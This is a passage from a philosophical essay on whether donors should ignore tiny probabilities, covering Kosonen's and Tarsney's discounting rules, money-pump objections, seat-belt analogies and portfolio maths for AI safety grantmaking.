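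Kosonen calls this the *outcome individuation problem*. Any outcome has a negligible probability if it is described in enough detail, and there is no obvious right amount of detail. The consequences can be absurd. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct in the next century, with every minute equally likely, and a 1% chance of surviving. Extinction in any particular minute has a probability of about 1 in 53 million. Now suppose someone ignores probabilities below one in a million, and treats extinction in each minute as a separate outcome but survival as a single one. They would ignore the entire 99% chance of extinction and treat survival as certain.

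Treating two outcomes as different only if one is better than the other is a partial solution. It rules out distinctions based on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the asteroid. But extinction on Monday and extinction on Tuesday still count as different outcomes, because an extra day of life for everyone is slightly better if people's lives are good.

A donor could instead group similar outcomes before discounting. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests this for cases in which the payoff could be any number between 0 and 1, so that each exact number has a probability of zero. It proposes adding up the probabilities over a neighbourhood of similar payoffs until the total is above the threshold. But this needs a limit on how wide a neighbourhood can be. If a donor can always widen it until the total is above the threshold, they never ignore anything, and discounting no longer protects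 them from Pascal's mugging.

### Ignoring the best and worst futures

Tail discounting, which Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, avoids the problem of dividing outcomes. An agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes a total probability of *t* from each end, rescales the remaining probabilities, and then maximizes expected value. An outcome stays in if the chance of something at least as good and the chance of something at least as bad are both above *t*. Splitting extinction into a million extinctions on different dates makes no difference, since they keep their places in the ranking and their total probability stays the same.

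Suppose there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) of a future worse than extinction, a 0.1% chance of extinction caused by AI, and a 94.9% chance of something better. With Buffon's threshold, Shivani removes 0.01% of the probability from the worst outcomes and 0.01% from the best. When she rescales the rest, the probability of extinction rises from 0.1% to 0.10002%, and her donation is worth practically the same as before.

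Extinction therefore counts as long as better and worse futures are both likely enough. Kosonen thinks they are. Technology might make life much better, but the suffering of people and animals might already outweigh everything good in the world, and might continue to do so. If so, even the 1 in 15 billion risk of extinction by asteroid counts, because extinction is in the middle of the ranking. The risk from AI would count as long as better futures are likely. Even if nothing could be worse than extinction, removing 0.01% from the bottom of the ranking would leave most of a 0.1% risk in place.

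The reason for not ignoring extinction can also apply to the mugger's offer. If Pascal thinks he has a reasonable chance of enjoying a thousand quadrillion happy days anyway, for instance in heaven, then that outcome isn't in the tail, so he can't ignore it when the mugger offers it and may have to pay.

Tail discounting also leads to inconsistent decisions over time, which Kosonen calls its "one big problem" in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The thesis gives an example with a 1% threshold. Someone holds a ticket that has a 98% chance of paying $1 and a 2% chance of turning into a coin flip between winning $1 and losing $1 million. Before the flip, the holder can give up the gamble and get $0, free of charge. If they face the flip, they will obviously give it up. At the outset, however, they would prefer not to have that option. Without it, the ticket has a 1% chance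 of losing $1 million, which tail discounting removes, so the ticket seems to be worth $1. With the option, the ticket has a 2% chance of paying nothing, and tail discounting removes only half of that, so the ticket seems to be worth 99 cents.

The holder would therefore pay up to a cent to give up the option of swapping. They could get the same result for free by resolving not to swap, but they would then have to go through with the coin flip. The size of the possible loss makes no difference. By the same reasoning, a foundation that used tail discounting could pay to give up its right to cancel a dangerous project.

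Someone who thinks Shivani's chance is too small to bother with will find tail discounting unsatisfactory for a simpler reason: it recommends the AI donation. Kosonen describes a variant that does not. Shivani ranks the differences her donation might make compared with doing nothing, rather than the outcomes themselves, and removes the tails of that ranking. Preventing extinction is an enormous difference with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so she would ignore it if her threshold were higher than that.

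### Ignoring the chance of making a difference

State discounting captures more directly the thought that Shivani almost certainly won't make a difference. A *state* is a way the world might be that settles what happens under each option. Kosonen focuses on a version called *baseline state discounting*, in which Shivani compares each option with doing nothing and ignores any state whose probability is below the threshold. There are three states for the AI donation.

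| | Catastrophe whatever she does | Catastrophe only if she does nothing | No catastrophe whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Just under 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| Donate to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If *t* is above 1 in 10 billion, Shivani deletes the middle column. The two rows are then identical, so the donation is worth no more than doing nothing. Kosonen treats the bednets as certain to save two lives (rounded down from 2.5), so Shivani should buy them instead. Monton's threshold is lower than 1 in 10 billion, so with it she keeps the middle column and gives to AI safety.

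Kosonen lets ignored states break ties, but this changes little. Shivani would then prefer the AI donation to an otherwise equally good option, but any certain benefit, however small, would outweigh it. In the same interview, Kosonen calls this the strongest of three arguments that discounting undermines concern for the far future, then answers it by counting what all donors can achieve together.

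A donation that could backfire would add a fourth state, in which a catastrophe happens only if Shivani gives. If that state is also improbable enough, she ignores it too. Ignoring it is convenient for a donor who finds such risks hard to estimate, but the same rule would allow a company to add a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction for a small, certain profit.

### Choosing how to divide the states

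The table gives this result only because its columns depend on whether an AI catastrophe happens. One could divide the states much more finely. Suppose Shivani's bednets protect 5,000 people and will save exactly two of them, with every pair equally likely. There are about 12.5 million possible pairs. If she treats each pair as a separate state, every state in which the bednets help has a probability below one in a million, so by the same reasoning the bednets are worthless too.

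Kosonen argues that the least arbitrary way to divide states is by the value of what happens in them. This solves the problem for bednets, because saving one pair is as good as saving another. But AI catastrophes could differ in value in many ways, and so could the futures that follow if someone prevents them. A project might have a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, split evenly among a million scenarios that all differ slightly in value. Each scenario would then have a probability of 1 in 10 million. A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million would ignore the whole project, despite its 10% chance of success.

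Dividing states by value can also make an improvement count against an option. Kosonen illustrates this with two space programmes that might extend humanity's lifespan. Without either, humanity survives for one billion years. The programmes cost the same small amount, and their results depend on which of four events happens.

| Event | Probability | Lifespan with programme 1 | Lifespan with programme 2 |
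|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

The programmes differ only if event B happens, and then programme 1 is better, so programme 1 statewise dominates programme 2. But suppose the threshold is just above 2%, and the value of a future is its length in billions of years.

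With programme 1, events B and C both lead to five billion years, so they form one state with a probability of 2%. The planner ignores this state and rescales the rest, which gives (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.98, or about 1.03 billion years. With programme 2, event B leads to two billion years, so it joins event A in a state with a probability of 4%. The planner then ignores only event C, which gives (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.99, or about 1.04 billion years. The planner therefore chooses programme 2, although it is worse than programme 1 in event B and no better in any other. Without discounting, and leaving out the cost, the values are 1.11 billion years for programme 1 and 1.08 billion for programme 2.

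Programme 1 loses because its better result in event B puts that event into a group that the planner ignores. A threshold of 2% is unrealistically high, but Programme 1 would still lose with a threshold just above one in a million if events A, B and C were each 20,000 times less likely.

A planner could avoid this particular mistake by first rejecting every option that another one dominates, then ignoring small probabilities. Kosonen finds this ad hoc but allows that some people may think it worth the loss of simplicity. The extra step would not affect Shivani's choice between bednets and AI safety, because each does better than the other in some states.

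She could also compare her options directly with each other instead of with doing nothing, but this can make her preferences go round in a circle. In another of Kosonen's examples, an AI catastrophe has a probability of 5% and Shivani ignores differences below 2%. She has three options:

- Bednets save two lives and leave the risk at 5%.
- A pure AI safety project lowers the risk to 3%.
- A mixed project lowers the risk to 4% and saves one life.

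The pure project beats bednets because a difference of two percentage points in risk counts. Bednets beat the mixed project because a difference of one point does not count, and bednets save two lives rather than one. The mixed project beats the pure one because the difference in risk is again only one point, and the mixed project saves a life.

If Shivani considers all three options at once, she has to split the two-point difference between bednets and the pure project into two states of 1% each, because the mixed project prevents the catastrophe in only one of them. She ignores both states and buys bednets, though she would have chosen the pure project if bednets were the only alternative. A foundation that worked this way could withdraw support from one grant because a weaker application arrived.

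### What it takes to exclude the donation

To exclude Shivani's AI donation but keep the bednets, a donor needs a threshold above 1 in 10 billion and has to apply it to the difference the donation makes. They also have to divide the states of the world by whether an AI catastrophe happens. This is reasonable if the only question is whether the money will prevent such a catastrophe, but harder to justify for someone who cares about extinction whatever the cause. Suppose a grant has a 0.6 in a million chance of preventing extinction by AI and a separate 0.6 in a million chance of preventing it by a pandemic. With a threshold of one in a million, the donor ignores the grant if they treat the two causes as different states, but counts it if they ask only whether humanity survives.

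Even if a donor can settle how to divide the states, they can't properly compare options whose probabilities fall below the threshold. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Suppose one AI safety charity could use Shivani's $10,000 to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 2 million, while another could lower it by 1 in 10 billion but would also send her a mug. With a threshold of one in a million, she ignores both reductions and chooses the charity with the mug, even though the other would reduce the risk 5,000 times as much. Breaking ties by expected value doesn't help, because the mug prevents a tie.

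The size of each payment matters too. At Kosonen's rate, a donation of $100,000 lowers the risk by 1 in a billion. If that is Shivani's threshold, a single donation of $100,000 is just large enough to count. But if she gives $10,000 a year for ten years and judges each donation separately, she treats each one as worthless.

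## Seat belts and other small risks that one person takes many times

Drivers face the same difficulty as a donor who gives in instalments. Greaves and MacAskill use driving and cycling to defend acting on small probabilities. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, as does cycling 35 miles, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet to reduce that risk. They think people can improve the far future with a probability well above one in a million. If they are right, trying to do so should be no more fanatical than wearing a seat belt.

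*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay from 2025, replies that putting on a seat belt takes almost no effort. The essay argues that fanaticism is troubling because it can require enormous sacrifices for a tiny chance of success, whereas wearing a belt is more like picking up a free lottery ticket from the pavement.

In a note, the essayist tests this by comparing each sacrifice with what is at stake. Suppose $100 million can either save 100,000 people alive today or buy a one-in-a-million chance of averting an AI catastrophe and so saving 10¹⁴ future lives. The 100,000 lives sacrificed are a billionth of the future lives at stake. The seat belt is a fair comparison if fastening it is about a billionth as bad as dying. The essayist doubts that it is that bad, but distrusts any intuition about so small a number. A rough calculation suggests the ratio is about right. Someone with 50 years left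 to live has 1.6 billion seconds, and a billionth of that is 1.6 seconds, about how long it takes to fasten a belt.

Seat belts may not seem fanatical because buckling one takes so little time, but preventing a fatal crash isn't worth even 1.6 seconds to someone who treats its probability as zero. The chance that the belt saves the driver's life is also smaller than the chance of a fatal crash. If belts prevent half of all deaths (a round figure for illustration), wearing one for 500 miles has a 1 in 2 million chance of saving the driver. Someone who applied a threshold of one in a million to that journey would leave the belt off.

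### One mile at a time

The essay's other objection is that the comparison depends on the choice of 500 miles. At the same rate, a single mile carries a risk of 1 in 500 million. A driver who ignores risks below 1 in 10 million would wear a belt for a 500-mile journey but not for a one-mile trip, so she could cover the same distance in 500 one-mile trips without ever wearing one. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because she can always divide the road into shorter stretches. With a threshold of 1 in 10 billion, she could ignore the risk of any stretch shorter than about 260 feet.

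Someone who maximizes expected value doesn't have this problem. For a driver with 50 years left to live, the risk of death from driving one mile shortens life by about three seconds on average, and a belt that prevents half of all deaths saves about 1.6 seconds. Leaving injuries aside, that benefit is roughly equal to the effort of fastening the belt. On a 500-mile trip, the belt saves 13 minutes for the same effort. Trip length matters here only because a driver who makes 500 one-mile trips has to fasten the belt 500 times.

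The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised a related problem for discounting in 2016. Kosonen reports that Monton and the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith answered that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together. On this view, the driver should decide whether to wear a belt as a general policy, and compare the threshold with the risk from all her driving rather than just the next mile.

Monton doesn't explain how to do this, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to. It puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. That doesn't match the rate of 1 in 500 million per mile, which gives someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000. Either figure is far above the usual thresholds, so the driver should wear a seat belt on every trip. By the same reasoning, Shivani should judge ten yearly gifts of $10,000 as a single gift of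 $100,000.

### Which choices belong together

One reader of the essay asked how to apply the rule to a person who will take a single car journey in their life and doesn't know how long it will be. The essayist replied that the person should work out the probabilities of the different lengths, group the lengths so that each group is probable enough to count, and then take the expected value. For example, if the journey is equally likely to be one mile or 1,000 miles, the risk of death is half of 1 in 500 million plus half of 1 in 500,000, or just over one in a million.

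The same reader asked whether driving and cycling belong together. Suppose someone will drive 400 miles and cycle 25 miles in their lifetime. The driving carries a 0.8 in a million risk of death, and the cycling about 0.7 in a million. If the threshold is one in a million, the person ignores both risks when judging them separately but counts them when judging them together. The essayist suggested grouping all decisions that might kill the person, since it makes little difference whether they die in a car or on a bicycle. The reader pointed out that someone who may separate cars from bicycles may also separate main roads from side roads, and so push each risk back below the threshold.

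Grouping everything avoids that trick, but the threshold then lets people ignore very few risks. Suppose someone makes 100,000 slightly dangerous choices in a lifetime and ignores the total risk only if it is below one in a million. They can then ignore the average choice only if its risk is below one in 100 billion. The essayist accepts that a person who adds up risks this way may refuse to take very small ones, but denies that this lowers the threshold itself. The threshold does stay the same, but in practice the person will behave much like someone who never ignores any risk.

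Another reader offered a different reason to wear the belt. If a driver talks herself out of it today with an argument that would work equally well on any other day, she will probably use the argument again, and the risks will add up. She should therefore commit to always wearing a belt. This justifies judging her own choices together, because she can influence what she does in the future. She has much less influence over other people, and one small donor can hardly commit humanity to a strategy for reducing the risk of extinction. On this account, the reason for judging a person's own choices together doesn't show that they should also count what other donors give.

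The essayist answered that the driver's habits are irrelevant. Even if today's decision has no effect on tomorrow's, a driver who reasons mile by mile will never wear a belt. This is right about the outcome, but it doesn't explain why the earlier and later miles should matter to a decision about this one.

The two explanations differ on whether an old woman should wear a seat belt for the last mile she will ever drive. The argument from habit gives her no reason to, because she has no future trips to protect. If she judges all her driving together, she should wear it, because her total lifetime risk is large. Yet the essayist says that wearing a belt may be fanatical for someone who will drive only one mile in their life. Both people face the same danger on that mile, and they differ only in the distance the woman has already driven safely. By the same reasoning, a donor who has given nine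 times would have a reason to make a tenth gift that a new donor would lack, even if both gifts would achieve the same.

### Averaging before ignoring

Combining small chances before applying the threshold raises a question the essay calls the order of operations. If someone combines all of an option's possible outcomes first, they get its expected value and have nothing left to ignore. If they ignore small probabilities first, they may throw out every outcome of an option that is sure to turn out well. They therefore have to combine some outcomes but not all.

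The essay first tries combining as few as possible, just enough to get above the threshold. It tests this with a threshold of one in a million, a certain gain of one unit of value, and two gambles:

- A has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ten million units and a 1 in 1.5 million chance of one unit.
- B has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ten million units and a 1 in 1.5 million chance of nine million units.

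Both gambles otherwise yield nothing. Each prize's probability is below the threshold, but the chance of winning something is about 1.3 in a million, which is above it. Averaging the two prizes turns A into a 1.3 in a million chance of about five million units, and B into the same chance of 9.5 million units. A is then worth 6.7 units and B 12.7, so both are worth more than the certain unit.

This is reasonable for B, because both of its prizes are enormous. But nearly all of A's value comes from a single 1 in 1.5 million chance, which the person had decided to ignore. Adding an equally small chance of one unit makes the person count that chance after all. A mugger could exploit this by adding a small chance of a trivial prize to his usual offer.

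The essay therefore adds a tolerance, which limits how much two payoffs can differ and still be combined. The limit could be a fixed amount, such as 1,000 units, or a ratio, such as a factor of ten. The table uses a ratio.

| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Choice among A, B and one unit for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore small probabilities first | 0 | 0 | The certain unit |
| Average the two prizes first | 6.7 | 12.7 | B |
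| Average only prizes within a factor of ten | 0 | 12.7 | B |

The tolerance sets the limit that the essay's earlier idea of "neighbourhoods" needed, and it gives sensible results for A and B. With more than two prizes, however, it can give the same gamble different values. Suppose a gamble has a 0.6 in a million chance of each of three prizes, worth 1 million, 8 million and 64 million units. The middle prize is within a factor of ten of both the others, but the smallest and largest are too far apart to combine. Grouping the middle prize with the smallest makes the gamble worth 5.4 units, because the largest prize is then alone and doesn't count. Grouping it with the largest makes the gamble worth 43.2 units. The essay doesn't specify which grouping to use.

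The essayist admits that the approach fails in a harder case, a gamble with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times larger than the one before. No two payoffs are close enough to combine, so the person ignores them all and values the gamble at nothing, although it is certain to pay. The essayist replies that no theory handles this gamble well, since its expected value is also many orders of magnitude away from almost all of its possible payoffs. That is fair, but the simpler gamble with three prizes raises the same doubt without such extreme numbers.

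### Paying to give up a choice

Judging similar choices together is meant for someone who makes the same kind of choice many times. But Kosonen describes a problem that arises with only two choices, each made once. A person who ignores every outcome whose probability falls below a threshold may pay to give up an option, like the ticket holder who used tail discounting.

Suppose a donor values every dollar equally and ignores probabilities below one in a million. She has a free lottery ticket with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of winning. If she wins, she can take $1 million or toss a coin for $10 million. (Kosonen's example is abstract, and these figures are invented.) Once she has won, she will toss the coin, because an even chance of $10 million is worth $5 million.

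Before the draw, however, if she plans to toss the coin, her chance of ending up with any money is 0.75 in a million. She ignores that chance, so the ticket seems worthless. If she planned to take the $1 million instead, her chance would be 1.5 in a million and the ticket would be worth $1.50. She would therefore pay a dollar to get rid of the coin toss, even though she could have the same ticket for free by declining to toss the coin.

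The donor has violated *Independence*, the principle that if one prize is better than another, then any chance of the better prize is better than the same chance of the other, all else being equal. She prefers the coin toss to $1 million, but she prefers a 1.5 in a million chance of $1 million to a 1.5 in a million chance of the coin toss. Kosonen shows that naive, state and tail discounting all violate Independence in this way.

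Philosophers call this a *money pump*, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. It is supposed to show that something is wrong with the person's preferences. One could object that the donor never really had the free option, because she knew she would toss the coin if she won. Kosonen answers that this is no defence, because her own preferences made the option unavailable.

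Judging the two choices together, as Monton and Smith recommend for similar choices, doesn't help either unless the donor can stick to her decision. She could resolve before the draw to take the $1 million, and then take it even though she would rather toss the coin. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. It saves her a dollar here, but Kosonen shows that it can lead to disaster when the unlikely outcome is bad.

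A factory illustrates the problem. The owner expects to make $10 million and ignores probabilities below one in a million. There is a 2 in a million chance that an alarm will sound. If it does, the owner can shut the factory down and make nothing, or keep it running with a 49% chance of a disaster and a 51% chance of the usual profit. Before production starts, the two plans look like this:

- Keep running after an alarm: the chance of a disaster is 0.98 in a million, so the owner ignores it and counts the profit as certain.
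- Shut down after an alarm: there is a 2 in a million chance of losing the profit, which is above the threshold and costs $20 in expectation.

The owner therefore plans to continue production even if the alarm sounds. After hearing the alarm, an owner who stuck to this plan would accept a 49% chance of a disaster, however many people it might kill. An owner who expected to abandon the plan at that point would pay up to $20 in advance to have an engineer disconnect the emergency switch. Kosonen considers this result unacceptable whether or not anybody exploits it, and it is a more serious objection than the lost dollar.

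The donor could instead make each choice without considering what she will do later. She would then keep her free ticket and toss the coin if she won. But a seller can exploit her by reversing the offers. Suppose her ticket leads only to the coin toss, so she regards it as worthless. She pays the seller a dollar to replace the toss with a certain $1 million. If she wins, he offers her the toss again and she accepts, which leaves her with the gamble she started with and one dollar less.

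Judging each choice separately can also undo the discounting altogether. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is just below 1%. A gambler gets a 1% chance of $10 and otherwise loses one cent. If he wins, he is offered a 1% chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise, and if he wins again, a 1% chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise. Each gamble is good enough to accept on its own. But his chance of winning all three is one in a million, far below his threshold, and a few more rounds would make it as small as any chance a mugger offers. He goes wrong by not multiplying chances that are each above the threshold, whereas the driver in the seat belt case fails to add up risks that are each below it.

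Kosonen also considers a rule against paying for something one could have for free. The rule stops the donor from paying to remove the coin toss, but it doesn't apply if a seller offers her a ticket with a very slightly different chance of winning, because that ticket isn't exactly what she could have had for free.

People who maximize expected value can also be money-pumped, in games like the St. Petersburg game, if value has no upper limit. This weakens the claim that money pumps show discounting small probabilities to be uniquely irrational. But the discounter's problems are closer to ordinary life, since they require only a lottery ticket or a factory with an alarm.

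### Cibinel's dilemma

The tolerance rule was an attempt to ignore the mugger's prize without ignoring a gamble that is sure to pay. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, none of which a sensible person would ignore. For example, a lottery might have ten million tickets, each of which wins a slightly different sum between $1 million and $2 million. A discounter needs a procedure for telling these harmless cases from the mugger's offer. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any such procedure will either give fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected value theory or produce circular preferences.

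The tolerance rule and tail discounting both give each option a fixed value on a single scale and recommend the option with the highest value, so neither can produce a circle of preferences. But both can still make fanatical recommendations when the catastrophe itself is likely. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% and a project would lower it by 1 in 10²⁰. Extinction and survival are each far too likely to ignore, so the whole reduction counts. If 10³⁰ future lives are at stake, the project is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, and both rules rank it above saving a million people for certain.

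Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that real choices usually make a tiny difference to a probability that isn't itself tiny. A voter almost always thinks her candidate has some middling chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly, rather than no chance without her vote and a tiny chance with it. Likewise, humanity has some chance of avoiding extinction without any one donor's help. Someone who dislikes fanaticism presumably dislikes it in these cases too, so a rule that covers only tiny probabilities, and not tiny *differences* in probability, misses most of what bothers them.

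Putting an upper limit on the value of outcomes doesn't solve this either. Suppose someone accepts such a limit and thinks the future will probably be extremely good. Saving one more person then adds almost nothing to a world that is already close to the limit, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk may seem more important.

### Comparing slot by slot

Tarsney describes a rule, *quantile discounting*, that does ignore tiny differences. One divides each option's probability into many equal slots, orders them from the worst outcome to the best, and compares the two options slot by slot, starting with the worst of each. Under this rule, one should prefer option X if option Y is better in only a tiny share of the slots, no larger than the threshold, and X is better in a large enough share. This holds however much better Y is in its few slots.

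In Shivani's case, the rule gives the result that opponents of fanaticism want. If we divide the future into 10 billion equally likely slots, Kosonen's 0.1% risk means that 10 million of them contain an AI catastrophe. A $10,000 donation to AI safety removes the catastrophe from one of these. Bednets save two people whatever happens, so they do better in all the other slots. With a threshold of 1 in 10 billion or more, Shivani buys the bednets, and she would do the same if the risk of catastrophe were 50%.

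Quantile discounting always ranks a sure improvement above a small enough shift in probability, whatever the shift might achieve. Tarsney shows that this ranking is the source of the theory's problem, which is easiest to see with an unrealistically high threshold of 25%. Suppose someone draws a card, and the number of people saved depends on its suit.

| | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs | Spades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
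| Starting position | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After the fourth trade | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade saves one more person in three of the suits and three fewer in the other. Whoever makes the trade therefore has a 75% chance of a better result and a 25% chance of a worse one. The same is true when the results are arranged in slots from worst to best. For example, the second trade replaces 1, 5, 5, 5 with 2, 2, 6, 6, which is worse only in the second slot. The rule ignores a difference of 25%, so it recommends all four trades, which together return the person to the starting position.

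This makes the person vulnerable to the oldest kind of money pump. Levy (2014) explains in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that someone who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* may pay for a series of trades and end up with what they started with. If the card player is willing to pay a little for each improvement, they will make four payments for four trades and save nobody. Someone who maximizes the expected number of lives saved would pay nothing, because every row of the table averages four.

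In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) uses a cycle of this kind, which ends where it began. In the 2023 paper's slightly harsher cycle, each trade takes one more life from the suit that does worse, so a person who starts with five people saved for certain ends with four saved for certain.

The same construction works for any threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the person needs a million equally likely slots and makes a million trades. Each trade saves one more person in 999,999 of the slots and 999,999 fewer in the remaining one. Like driving a mile without a seat belt, each trade offers an almost certain small gain and a one-in-a-million chance of a large loss. After a million trades, the losses cancel all the gains. Tarsney notes the similarity to the older objection that small risks ignored one at a time can add up to near-certain catastrophe.

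Tarsney's proof relies on three assumptions:

- Preferences should not go round in a circle.
- If one outcome is better than another, getting it for certain is better than getting the other for certain.
- Any outcome could be at least slightly better, for example if someone lived a little longer.

No rule can satisfy all three and also prefer some sure improvement to every sufficiently small shift in probability. Tarsney thinks the ban on circular preferences is the only assumption one could plausibly give up.

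The argument resembles one by the philosopher Derek Parfit about small benefits. In his example, there are a million people and a million choices, each between giving one person an extra year of life and giving everybody an extra minute. Choosing the year every time could give each person one more year. Choosing the minute every time would give each person a million minutes, or nearly two years. Someone who prefers the year can sometimes reply that some trivial benefits, such as licks of a lollipop, never add up to something as important as a close friendship. Tarsney points out that there is no such reply for probabilities, because a million shifts of one in a million add up to certainty.

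### How long a cycle would have to be

The discounter's best reply is that no one will ever make that many trades. Tarsney grants that someone who ignores differences smaller than 1 in 10¹⁵ need not have any cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. At one trade a second, a cycle of that length would take about 32 million years, or about 70 million with Monton's threshold.

The reply is weaker for larger thresholds. At one trade per second, the cycle would take less than 12 days with a threshold of one in a million, and less than three hours with Buffon's 1 in 10,000. Real decisions take longer, but a foundation that makes 200 grants a year will make 10,000 in 50 years. It would still have to face the right choices in the right order, which is unlikely unless someone arranges them.

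A long cycle also protects the person only if they meet the options one pair at a time. If the card player had to choose from the whole table at once, even one with a million rows, they would reject each row in favour of the next. They would also reject the last row, which is the same as the starting position, in favour of the result of the first trade. Tarsney calls the length of the cycle a mitigating circumstance but still thinks that accepting circular preferences is a big sacrifice to make to avoid fanaticism.

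Tarsney suggests leaving some preferences unsettled and filling them in as one chooses. In the harsher version of the card game, which starts with five people saved for certain, the player begins with a single firm preference, for five people saved over four. She may accept the first trade, but whenever she accepts a trade, she must from then on rank what she gets at least as high as what she gave up. After three trades, she ranks her current gamble at least as high as five people saved, and therefore above four. She then refuses the fourth trade, which would leave her with four.

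This lets her favour sure improvements for as long as she can do so consistently. She also has to remember what she has already accepted, as the driver must if she adds up her miles. Someone who had made no earlier trades could consistently accept the fourth one, even though the gamble and the offer would be the same.

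## One funder making many independent grants

Unlike Shivani, or the driver who decides about her seat belt one mile at a time, a foundation can plan hundreds of long-shot grants in advance and judge them as a single budget. If the grants succeed or fail independently, the benefit of doing this depends on the number of grants and each one's chance of success.

### Three real portfolios

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research whose partners include governments, companies and philanthropists. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and chose 60. The fund has £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, and grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's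 *The Alignment Project*. The criteria in AISI's *How to apply* include whether a proposal is feasible and whether the team is likely to deliver, but not how much failure the fund will tolerate.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, spread a similar sum over many more grants. According to its host, EA Funds, it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000 each. EA Funds has launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants will typically be below $150,000. It tells donors to expect most grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional big success to make up for the rest.

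Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to the head of this grantmaking in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The 2026 total is on track to pass $1 billion. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

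### Hits-based giving

Philanthropists call the idea that a few successes can make up for many failures *hits-based giving*, a term from a 2016 essay by Open Philanthropy. In the essay, Open Philanthropy compares philanthropy to venture capital, where a handful of companies produce most of the profit. It treats a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and accepts projects that are more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value is high enough.

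The essay's main evidence is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A funder with one such success and a long list of failures would still have done very well. The essay acknowledges that focusing on famous successes may hide how many similar projects failed, but argues that its examples don't come from a huge pool.

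In the current version, *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving is a little more cautious. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It also thinks its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. This can be a practical reason to choose the safer of two grants even when the riskier one is estimated to do more good.

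A funder who backs 22 independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 90% chance of at least one success. Opponents of fanaticism worry about probabilities much smaller than 10%. Someone can accept a 10% chance of success without being committed to accepting a chance of 1 in 10 billion.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a funder makes *N* grants, each with a probability *p* of success. Each grant fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the grants are independent, the chance that they all fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

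1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

When *N* × *p* is small, the chance that at least one grant succeeds is very close to *N* × *p*. It is slightly lower if there is more than one grant, because adding the probabilities double-counts the cases in which two grants succeed.

| Number of grants | Chance of success for each | *N* × *p* | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
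| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

In the first case, at least one grant will probably succeed. In the second, the portfolio is a thousand times as likely to succeed as any single grant but still has a 99.9% chance of achieving nothing. The last row uses the chance that Shivani's $10,000 donation makes a difference. At $10,000 per grant, 100 million grants would cost $1 trillion, about a thousand times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

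If each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 99.8%. It would be 45% if each grant had a 1% chance, and 0.006% if each had a one-in-a-million chance. Even the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants would have only a 0.08% chance of at least one success if each had a one-in-a-million chance.

These figures depend on the projects succeeding or failing independently, which is plausible for the three AISI describes: an AI system designed to explain and check its own hypotheses, economic research on incentives for AI systems, and a new method for making training more predictable. The mathematics behind the training method could fail without affecting the economic research.

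A funder who makes long-shot grants will also struggle to learn what *p* is. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Coefficient Giving, observes that it is harder to learn from an approach in which failures are common than from one in which they are rare. By the formula, if each grant has a 1% chance of success, an unbroken run of failures becomes less than 5% likely after about 300 grants. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about three million grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's entire record could therefore show that a 1% estimate was too optimistic, but it could not distinguish one in a million from zero.

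### Success at what?

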